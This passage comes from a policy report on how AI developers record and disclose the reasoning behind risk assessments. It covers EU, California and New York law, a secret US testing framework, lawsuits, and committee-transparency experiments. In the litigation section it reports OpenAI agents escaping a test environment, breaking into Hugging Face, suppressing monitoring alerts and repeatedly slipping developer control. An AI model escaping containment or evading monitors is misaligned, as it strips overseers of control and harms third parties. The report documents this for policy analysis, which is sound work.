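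*Evaluating AI Companies' Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria and gives the reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that disputes its grade can identify the score it thinks is wrong and respond to the reasoning behind it. Other researchers can weight the criteria differently and recalculate the totals.

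The graders could be this open because the frameworks were already public, so they had no confidential information to protect and no access to lose. But they could grade only what companies had promised to do, and a company with an excellent framework might not follow it.

An auditor with confidential access could still use the method by giving a separate rating and reason for each claim, and withholding only the reasons that would reveal protected material. METR already does part of this in its reviews, which rate each of the developer's main claims separately on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. In the review of automated research, METR marked the main conclusion "agree" but the analysis behind it "significant issue(s)", which a single overall verdict would have hidden.

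## What AI laws require developers to keep, file and publish

Anthropic and METR agreed on who would read which parts of the record. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to set minimum requirements by law. Their rules treat keeping a record of the reasoning, filing it with an authority, and publishing it as separate duties. The European rules rely mainly on filing, while California and New York rely more on published summaries.

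### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is optional, and companies can show compliance with the Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

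A company that signs writes two main documents. One is its framework, which sets out general rules: how much risk the company will accept and why, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and who is responsible for assessing risk. The framework must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to go ahead. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, within five business days of confirming the text.

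The other document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers a particular model, and the company sends it to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. It describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The company publishes a summary, without details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has everything it needs.

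The Code also requires signatories to keep track of relevant information before an accident, because the information that would explain one is often dispersed, and parts of it may be gone by the time the company learns that something went wrong. These records must include the main decisions in their risk assessments. Each new version of the framework needs a changelog describing how and why it changed. At least every twelve months, signatories also review whether they followed their own framework and list any lapses with the reasons for them. An honest review lets a company correct its practices, but it also produces a document that would interest anyone who wanted to sue the company.

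EU law requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. In the invented example of the cyber-risk panel, the AI Office would have a good chance of learning that testers stopped each attempt after two hours, but the public would learn this only if the company chose to mention it in the summary.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the reasoning behind it. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

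AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, for example by narrowing a threshold, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

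With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They do not have to publish the assessments themselves, so the hypothetical panel's summary could leave out the two-hour limit. That omission might be illegal, because the Act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

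Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR checked similar labels against the redacted passages in Anthropic's report, but the Act assigns no one to check developers' descriptions against the unredacted text.

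The five-year rule applies only to text that a developer redacts from a published document. It does not cover test logs, dissents or minutes that were never in the document. A developer that writes a full report and redacts ten passages must justify and keep all ten, while one that publishes a thin summary has nothing to justify or keep. This gives developers a slight incentive to leave material out, and a duty to keep the underlying assessment would remove that incentive.

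Developers also use their most capable models internally, often before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish such assessments, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary, which makes it hard for the office to verify the summary.

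SB 53 comes closest to protecting dissent in its chapter on whistleblowers. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees who work on the most serious risks, give those who use it monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Those employees can also report concerns to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. An outvoted employee on the hypothetical panel could use the channel to get a written dissent to the board. But the employee would need to believe either that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" or that the company had broken the Act, for instance by ignoring its own framework. A disagreement over a borderline test score may not meet either condition. The panel's two outside experts would have no protection, because the amendments also removed contractors from this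 part of the bill.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies much of this, including the rules on summaries, redactions and five-year retention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make further rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

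New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their framework, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by making vague promises. New York's regulator has some defence against this because it can insist on detail.

The New York text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts summaries of internal risk from the state's freedom-of-information law if developers file them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but someone who wanted the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

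The table compares the three sets of rules across the five layers of the record.

| Layer | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Filed in the Model Report; summary published where necessary | Summary of results published; summary on internal use filed | As in California |
| Rationale | Filed: which risks the company accepts, and why | Published: how the company sets and applies its thresholds | As in California, but "in detail" |
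| Evidence and methods | Filed: details of the analysis and safeguards | Summary published; any redacted text kept for five years | As in California |
| Reviews and dissents | Filed: how outside input affects decisions | Published: extent of outside evaluation. Staff warnings go to directors | Published: extent of outside evaluation |
| Drafts, minutes and transcripts | Main decisions kept and shown to the AI Office on request; no duty to file minutes | No duty | No duty in the Act |

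Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three sets of rules in the table requires anyone to publish a dissent.

### A federal review with an unpublished procedure

In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine advanced models before their release. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

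The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August and then went to court, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, which Allen (2026) wrote for the organisation. It sought the text of the US government's AI evaluation framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the government's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the scheme. The government produced 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly".

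On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had to supply an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government invoked exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged communications within government, and said it could not separate out any part for release.

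The last of those exemptions exists partly to protect deliberation. It fits a finished framework less well than it fits another item in the index, a draft executive order from May that includes a discussion with government lawyers. Even Sunstein, who is cautious about disclosing internal debates, would count finished rules as an output. Classification could separately justify withholding some passages, even if the framework is final.

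Secrecy about the procedure makes any verdict hard to interpret. If a company releases a model after a government review, outsiders don't know which tests officials ran, what result would have worried them, or what officials could have done about it. The government has good reason to hide test questions, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't justify hiding the basic procedure, such as who runs the tests and who sees the results. A developer that publishes its own framework and a one-line verdict gives readers more information than a government review with a secret procedure.

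### How lawsuits affect what people write down

The risk of litigation may discourage developers from keeping records more than any of these laws encourages them to. Internal assessments can become evidence in court, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled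 the public about them.

Much of the material in the complaint came from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

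A cautious company lawyer could conclude from this that staff should write less. A claimant trying to show that a developer acted knowingly, or should have foreseen the harm, needs evidence of what the developer's staff thought at the time. If the hypothetical model later helped someone break into a company network, the claimant's lawyer would start with the dissent that estimated 18 to 24 successes in longer tests. Without it, the lawyer would need other evidence that the panel saw the danger.

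Saying little has not protected OpenAI either. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and argues from this that the true extent of the problem is unknown. Days earlier, four organisations brought a similar complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by drawing on press coverage of incidents, which shows that claimants can start a case without internal records. The four organisations also sued the company with the fullest public risk reports alongside companies that publish much less.

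Good records can also help a careful developer defend itself. A company accused of negligence has to show that it took reasonable care, and under SB 53 a developer accused of a misleading statement can argue that it acted in good faith. Notes made at the time are the best evidence for both, because an explanation written after an accident would look like an excuse. If the panel's file showed that members considered the dissent, ran longer tests because of it and found only 11 successes, the dissent would help the developer.

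Whether recording warnings raises or lowers a developer's legal losses depends on how it responds to them. Suppose that, after an accident, a developer loses 40% of the cases against it if it has no record of a warning, 25% if it recorded a warning and answered it carefully, and 80% if it recorded a warning that nobody answered. On these invented numbers, recording warnings lowers the developer's losses if it answers more than about 73% of them properly. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a strong reason to avoid keeping records only for careless developers, whose records outsiders most need to see. This is an argument for making retention compulsory, although no law can stop colleagues from settling sensitive questions by phone.

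A court can still order a developer to hand over records that are withheld from the public. SB 53 exempts developers' filings from the public-records law, so people cannot request them from the state, but the exemption does not protect the developer's own copies from a subpoena. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make companies more willing to report, but it does not prevent claimants from using the facts. Legislators could go further and bar claimants from using filed assessments. Staff could then write more freely, but people harmed by a model would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect opinions and dissents while leaving test results available.

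### What has been tried so far

California said that the Hugging Face break-in, an early test of SB 53's incident-reporting rule, did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Amendments to the bill had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, says the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill.

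California has therefore pursued the case with a subpoena and older laws. The cover of the complaint cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Those older powers may be more useful for obtaining the deliberation record, since SB 53 requires only summaries.

Other provisions have had little or no testing. No court appears to have ruled on how well a developer must justify a redaction, how much a summary can leave out, or what counts as good faith. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue an aggregated, anonymized report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. It may have little to report, because the law defines them narrowly. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and its first annual report is due in 2028.

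The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Because Model Reports are confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether companies write them candidly or the AI Office questions them closely. They could learn something by comparing a company's public summary with documents that later come out in an American lawsuit.

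## Models and laboratory experiments: how committees behave when watched

Fear of lawsuits can lead a risk panel to write less down, and so can concern for reputation, which also affects people who are unlikely to be sued. Economists have built mathematical models of how experts behave when outsiders can watch them deliberate, and a few researchers have tested such predictions in the laboratory. They had in mind committees such as those that set interest rates, not AI risk panels, so their results apply to those panels only as far as the incentives are similar.

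### Career concerns

An expert's next job or contract depends partly on what other people think of their ability. Nobody can see ability directly, so outsiders infer it from what they can observe. Economists call an expert's interest in that judgement "career concerns".

The economist Bengt Holmström showed that career concerns can make people work harder. Results depend on effort as well as ability, so extra effort makes a person look more able. If outsiders come to expect that effort, anyone who slacks looks worse than average. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, describe this as a disciplining effect, in which a person works harder the more outsiders see. On the invented cyber-risk panel, a member who expected readers might spend two days on the test logs instead of an hour, and notice that testers had stopped each attempt after two hours.

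Experts can also try to look able by saying what able experts usually say. Suppose that 80% of new AI models are safe, that half of all experts are able and always judge correctly, and that the other half are right 60% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, able experts warn of danger in 20% of cases and the others in 44%. A reader should therefore put the chance that an expert is able at about 31% after a warning and 59% after a reassuring report. In this invented example, experts who voice a real but uncertain worry damage their reputations. If the truth comes out later, a correct warning raises the estimate to about 63%, but a false alarm lowers it to zero.

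Andrea Prat drew a general lesson from incentives of this kind in 2005. As Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) summarise it in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, the people an expert works for always gain from seeing the consequences of the expert's actions, but they can lose from seeing the actions themselves. An expert whose actions are visible may ignore private information and do what an able expert would be expected to do. The benefit of seeing consequences is a reason for developers to publish incidents and later test results, whatever else they withhold. But the consequences of a risk verdict often stay invisible, because a capable attacker may never try to exploit a dangerous model. De Fine Licht and Naurin add that Prat counts the decision itself among the actions, and that politicians can seldom keep a decision secret. A company that puts a model on sale cannot keep its decision secret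 either.

Experts on a committee can also compare their views. Able people tend to see the same truth, while less able people make different mistakes, so agreeing with colleagues makes an expert look able. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 how this leads to herding, in which later speakers repeat earlier ones. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank applied similar reasoning to whole committees, whose members all look less competent if the public learns that they disagreed. Both models describe versions of the conformity effect, in which experts hide doubts or disagreement because others are watching.

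These arguments apply best to experts who are unsure of their own ability. An expert who knows that her information is good has less reason to follow the others, so disagreeing can look like confidence, and a weaker colleague may exaggerate a disagreement to get the same credit. Gilat Levy has modelled committees whose members know how able they are. Experts who are watched may thus record too little disagreement or too much. Readers can't tell from the vote alone whether the lone dissenter on the hypothetical panel had better evidence or wanted to seem independent, which is a reason to publish the argument along with the count.

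### How transcripts lead to pre-meetings

Swank and colleagues modelled what a committee does when it has to publish a transcript. Three experts choose between the status quo and a change. All of them start out sceptical of the change, and each then forms a private view. An able expert's view is always right and a less able expert's view is uninformative, but none of them knows which kind they are. They care about making the right decision and also about looking able.

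When they meet in private, the three members share their views honestly and then present a united front, but secrecy can still distort their decision. Suppose that change is the right choice only if all three views favour it. If the committee follows that rule, a decision to change shows the public that everyone agreed, while keeping the status quo may mean that the committee was split. If each member has an even chance of being able, the paper's formulas imply that the public would put the chance that a member is able at 64% after a change and 46% after no change. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes vote for change even when one of the three views is against it. Swank and colleagues conclude that citizens are right to be suspicious of secret decisions.

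A transcript removes this distortion, because the public can see the split whatever the committee decides. But members still want to hide the split, so they hold an unrecorded pre-meeting and then show agreement in the official one. If everyone attends the pre-meeting, the result is the same as if the official meeting were secret. If some members are missing, the decision rests on fewer views and is typically worse than it would be under secrecy, although the public learns more about how the two groups' views differ.

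On the hypothetical AI panel, the three employees could easily talk beforehand without the two outside experts. The company would then lose the experts' views, and the transcript would not show why. Swank and colleagues found that records from the US Federal Reserve broadly fit their predictions.

### A committee of two

In Fehrler and Hughes's game, two committee members who know their own ability choose between the status quo and a change, which needs both votes. Each option is equally likely to be right. Each member has probability *q* of being highly able and so knowing the right answer. Other members get a weak signal that is right with probability *σ*. The members announce which option their signals favour, tell each other how able they are if they wish, and then vote. Their only reward is an observer's estimate of their ability, made after the observer learns the right answer. In the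 laboratory, *q* was 0.25 and *σ* was 0.55.

Under secrecy, the observer sees only the joint decision and gives both members the same rating, so they have no reason to deceive each other. If either is highly able, they follow that member and are right. They can go wrong only if both have weak signals, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)², or 56.25%. Two weak signals are both wrong 20.25% of the time and conflict 49.5% of the time. When they conflict, the members choose each option equally often and are wrong in half the cases. Two weak members are therefore wrong 45% of the time, as often as one weak member alone. The overall error rate is (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*), or 25.3%, whichever option is right.

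Under full transparency, the observer sees the announcements, the discussion and the votes. Nobody wants to admit to a weak signal. A highly able member also never has a reason to change position, so anyone who announces one option and votes for the other has revealed a weak signal. Members therefore stick to what they first announced, even when a colleague's signal suggests that they are probably wrong. Each vote is right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*σ*, or 66.25%, which has different effects depending on the right answer:

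- **The status quo is right:** the committee errs only if both members vote for change. The probability is (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*)², or 11.4%.
- **Change is right:** the committee errs unless both members vote for it. The probability is 1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*)*σ*)², or 56.1%.

The average error rate is 33.8%. Openness has made the committee worse overall, but better at avoiding unjustified changes.

The hypothetical AI panel first voted three to two and later four to one, so a member changed sides. In this game, anyone who read the minutes would conclude that this member was a weak expert. If the panel had expected to publish its minutes, the member might have held out, whether the reason to switch was a good argument or pressure to meet the launch date.

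### The experiment in Zurich

In May 2013, Fehrler and Hughes had 132 students in Zurich play the game for 20 rounds. In each round, a coin toss selected one of two jars, and two students tried to guess which. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red, and the red jar held the reverse. Well-informed students received a ball of the jar's colour, and the others received a ball drawn at random from it. The two students exchanged messages, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The group's answer was blue unless both voted red. A third student, the observer, then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Observers earned more for accurate estimates, and voters earned more when the observer rated them highly.

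Each student played under one of three regimes. The observer saw either the group's decision alone, the decision and individual votes, or everything, including the chat.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the status quo was right (predicted / observed) | Errors when change was right (predicted / observed) | All errors observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 25.3% / 28.3% | 25.3% / 25.8% | 27.0% |
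| Decision and votes | 25.3% / 15.5% | 25.3% / 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Everything | 11.4% / 15.8% | 56.1% / 50.7% | 33.3% |

Full transparency clearly changed which mistakes the committees made. Errors fell from 28.3% to 15.8% when the status quo was right and rose from 25.8% to 50.7% when change was right, and both differences are statistically significant. The rise in total errors, from 27.0% to 33.3%, is less than one and a half times its standard error and could plausibly be due to chance, so it supports the paper's title less firmly than the shift between the two kinds of error does.

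The messages show how information got lost. Under secrecy, more than nine in ten students told their partner how well informed they were, and almost nobody lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half told their partner. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and just over half of these claims were false. Under secrecy, a poorly informed student always gave way to a partner who disagreed and claimed to know the answer, but this happened less than half the time when the observer was watching.

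Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that nobody would change sides while an observer watched, but the students were more cooperative than that. One reason may be that switching to the side of a partner who claimed to know the answer cost only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average. Some students may also have disliked lying or wanted the group to be right. Professionals whose careers are at stake might be less cooperative, or they might care more about the answer.

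Openness had the benefit of helping observers tell who was competent. When they saw everything, they rated well-informed voters about 31 percentage points higher than the others, compared with 16 points under secrecy. This would be useful to an organisation that has to decide whom to reappoint. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehrler and Hughes (2015) acknowledge that their analysis ignores any such gain.

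### Why publishing only the votes did not help

In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, committees that published their votes but kept their discussion private made errors about as often as fully transparent ones. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that these committees would do as well as secret ones, because the two members could confer freely and then both vote for the best answer.

The prediction assumed that members would share as much information as they credibly could. But when observers can see individual votes, the most able members benefit from withholding what they know. If an able member shares the answer, a weaker partner also votes correctly, and the observer can't tell them apart. A correct vote earns a rating of 33.5% with complete sharing and 37.7% if all members rely on their own signals, because fewer weak members then vote correctly.

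When only votes were public, well-informed students misreported their signal 19% of the time and stayed silent another 5% of the time. Under secrecy, they never did either. Once observers had seen the votes, they paid little attention to whether the group's decision was right, so a well-informed student lost nothing by misleading a partner, and some students seem to have realized this. When change was the right decision, pairs of poorly informed students with conflicting signals decided wrongly 76% of the time instead of the predicted 50%, because change required both votes and they seldom agreed on it.

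Fehrler and Hughes point out that a committee that confers in a secret pre-meeting and then votes in public is in much the same position. In theory, such pre-meetings could protect a committee's discussions from the harm that transparency does, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on this, because members may still compete for credit in private.

This is an argument against an AI developer publishing how each named panel member voted while keeping the discussion secret. Publishing only the count, such as four to one, gives each expert less to gain from withholding information, though Fehrler and Hughes did not test a count without names.

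### Who has to agree before a model is released

The experiment has opposite implications for AI safety depending on the voting rule. If a panel must be unanimous to release a model, withholding it is the status quo. A panel that behaved like the students would approve about 16% of dangerous models if it published everything, compared with 28% if it worked in secret. Publishing everything would also lead it to block about 51% of safe models, up from 26%.

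If the panel must be unanimous to stop a release, the figures swap, and publishing everything would raise the share of dangerous models that get through from about 26% to 51%. Real panels won't reproduce these percentages, but the direction follows from how experts behave when watched. They stick to their first positions and so rarely reach unanimity, which makes the default outcome, in this case release, more common.

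A developer should therefore choose its voting rule before deciding how much of the deliberation to publish. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it resembles a rule that everyone on the panel must agree before release. A company with a fixed launch date has the opposite default, because the release goes ahead unless everyone on the panel objects.

Fehrler and Hughes show that somebody who fears an unjustified change strongly enough will prefer transparency even though it leads to more mistakes. With their numbers, and if safe and dangerous models are equally common, a panel that needs unanimity for release should deliberate in the open when wrongly releasing a model is more than about 2.2 times as bad as wrongly withholding one. Many people would put the ratio well above that for a model that helps attackers.

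Majority voting gives no such protection. If the five members of the hypothetical panel had the same abilities as the members in the game and behaved as the theory predicts, a watched panel using majority rule would be wrong 21.6% of the time, whether the model was safe or dangerous, compared with 9.7% for a secret one. The watched panel would do worse because the member who knows the answer would no longer persuade the rest.

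Theorists also disagree about which way secrecy pushes a committee. In Levy's work, secrecy favours the status quo because weak members can hide by voting for whichever option needs less agreement. However, unlike the members of an AI panel, her committee members cannot talk to one another before they vote.

### What the game leaves out

The students were given their information rather than having to work for it, so the experiment could not detect a discipline effect. That effect might be large enough to reverse the result. In the game, a watched committee makes as few mistakes overall as a secret one if being watched raises its weak members' accuracy from 55% to about 66% and the secret committee's members don't improve. Reading the test logs properly could easily make that much difference on a real panel, but this experiment can't show whether the prospect of publication makes experts read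 them.

Nobody outside the committee could correct a mistake either, since observers only rated the voters. At the theoretical error rates, outsiders who read the full record would need to reverse one in four of the watched committee's mistakes, without overturning any correct decisions, to bring its errors down to the level under secrecy. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find errors, but METR could question the company, which readers of a transcript cannot do.

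Members of the game's committees also cannot check one another's claims. A student who says "I know it's red" can offer no proof, while an expert on an AI panel can point to a log of the model breaking into a network, which colleagues can check without first judging the expert's ability. The game therefore fits the parts of a risk assessment that rest on judgement, such as whether a test was hard enough, better than those that rest on records anyone can inspect.

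The effect of transparency depends largely on whether experts know how good they are. Fehrler and Hughes note that if members don't know their own ability, as in Visser and Swank's work, they have no reason to stick to their first announcement, since changing sides reveals nothing more about them. Transparency then does at least as well as secrecy. Forecasters who get regular feedback know roughly how accurate they are, but few people who assess catastrophic risks from AI have ever had their judgements checked against events. This weakens the case for hiding their deliberations.

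Career concerns also require outsiders to know who said what, so publishing arguments without names, or after a long delay, should weaken the incentive to pose. None of the three regimes in the Zurich experiment disclosed what was said without also disclosing who said it. The experiment therefore compares secrecy with fully attributed disclosure and leaves out many of the options in between that a developer could choose.

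### What audiences trust

Some advocates of openness expect it to increase public trust, regardless of how it affects the decision. Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested this by giving people short descriptions of decisions and varying how much the descriptions revealed.

In one experiment, which de Fine Licht and Naurin describe, upper secondary students read about a conference of student and teacher representatives and the school's principal. The conference set rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. The researchers assigned students at random to one of five versions:

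- The conference met behind closed doors and gave no reasons.
- It met behind closed doors and explained its reasons afterwards.
- It gave reasons, and students could have watched by webcam, but they read nothing from the debate.
- It gave reasons, students could have watched, and they read an extract in which members exchanged arguments and acknowledged good points.
- It gave reasons, students could have watched, and they read an extract in which members made demands and threats.

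Students rated the procedure least fair when it was closed and came without reasons. Adding reasons made it seem fairer, but adding a webcam as well made no significant difference. Students who read the respectful debate rated the procedure fairer than either closed-door version. Those who read the bargaining rated it fairer than the closed version without reasons, but not significantly fairer than the closed version with reasons. *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, a later paper on the experiment, concludes that full openness beats a careful explanation afterwards only if the debate comes close to the deliberative ideal. A committee that wants approval therefore has a reason to stage such a debate, and a pre-meeting would make that easier.

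More information can also reduce trust. In another experiment, members of the public read that health authorities would stop funding in vitro fertilisation to pay for more psychiatric care for adolescents. Trust in the health-care institutions was highest among those who were told nothing about how the authorities made the decision. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people dislike seeing "taboo trade-offs", such as weighing lives against money, even when they are unavoidable.

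De Fine Licht later compared two kinds of decision in an experiment with 1,032 participants (summarised in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). One was to close a library and fund a non-profit organisation instead, and the other was to build pedestrian crossings rather than traffic barriers. With full transparency, participants accepted the library decision even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest against the road-safety decision. They were less likely to protest against that decision if they saw only an explanation given afterwards.

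AI risk assessments involve similar trade-offs. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch starts from an acceptable probability of mass deaths, and publishing the discussion that produced such a number could cause outrage even if the number was sensible. A developer could use the possibility of outrage as an excuse for secrecy, but the people who bear the risk have a strong claim to know that somebody has decided how much of it is acceptable.

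The advantage of explaining reasons is less consistent than the school experiment suggests. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators of finance, education and health care. A control group read only a general description of the agency. The others read that it had given an offender a second chance and later imposed a sanction. Some of them also read about the decision process, the reasons, or both. Information about the decisions raised trust in the education and health regulators but not significantly in the financial one. Giving reasons raised trust more than the other forms of disclosure only for the education regulator. Across all three agencies, people who learned only the decision trusted the regulator about as much as people who also learned why or how it was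 made.

Actual minutes did worse in an earlier experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen's *Transparency of public decision-making* (2010). People who saw a local council's full minutes were more negative about the council than people who saw restricted information or none. But in *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations*, a survey experiment on trade negotiations, people thought less of an agreement that negotiators had reached in secret, whatever it contained.

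All these experiments measure whether people trust or accept a decision, not whether they should. If a transcript shows that a panel ignored its best evidence, a fall in trust is a good result. De Fine Licht and Naurin make the same point about openness that reveals corruption. If an AI developer decided how much to disclose based on what reassured readers most, it would sometimes tell them less.

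People may respond to how open a process seems rather than how open it is. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 participants, in which those who believed a process was transparent considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. A developer could therefore win trust by getting outsiders to praise its openness while publishing very little. An outside reviewer who vouches for a redacted report should state what the developer withheld, because many readers will rely on the endorsement without looking at the record.

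## A natural experiment: the US Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts

The students in Zurich played for small sums and had no careers at stake. The best evidence about professionals comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the United States. In 1993, most of its members learned that the Fed had kept a nearly word-for-word record of their private meetings for 17 years, and that outsiders would read it.

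### How the record came to light

The seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all join the committee's discussions, though only 12 of the 19 vote at any one meeting. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no word-for-word record was kept. Staff did record over the tapes, but they typed up the discussion first and kept a copy.

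Most FOMC members found out about the transcripts during a conference call on 15 October 1993, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2017). Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, and its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was about to testify before the House Banking Committee. Greenspan was evasive about the transcripts at first, but the Fed soon agreed to publish the old ones after a five-year delay. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995, though members had assumed since November 1993 that those transcripts would be published too.

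Greenspan had told Congress that committee members tried out new ideas on one another, rejected many of them, and changed their minds as evidence emerged. He warned that if they had to worry about half-formed thoughts becoming public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". An AI developer could make almost the same argument for keeping its risk panel's minutes private.

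Such predictions are usually impossible to check, because a committee that meets in secret leaves no record to compare with its later, public discussions. But the Fed's staff had kept transcripts of the secret meetings. The change came from Congress rather than from dissatisfaction with how members talked to one another, and it surprised nearly all of them. Four members had learned of the transcripts earlier, and if they had already become more careful, the comparison would understate the effect of disclosure.

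A serious weakness of the comparison is that no second committee stayed secret over the same years. The economy also changed, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published work that may have made discussion at every central bank more technical. After 1993 the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections.

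### Less dissent, fewer questions and more numbers

Formal votes reveal little about disagreement on this committee, because members often argue against the chair and then vote with him. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. To measure disagreement, the economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed.

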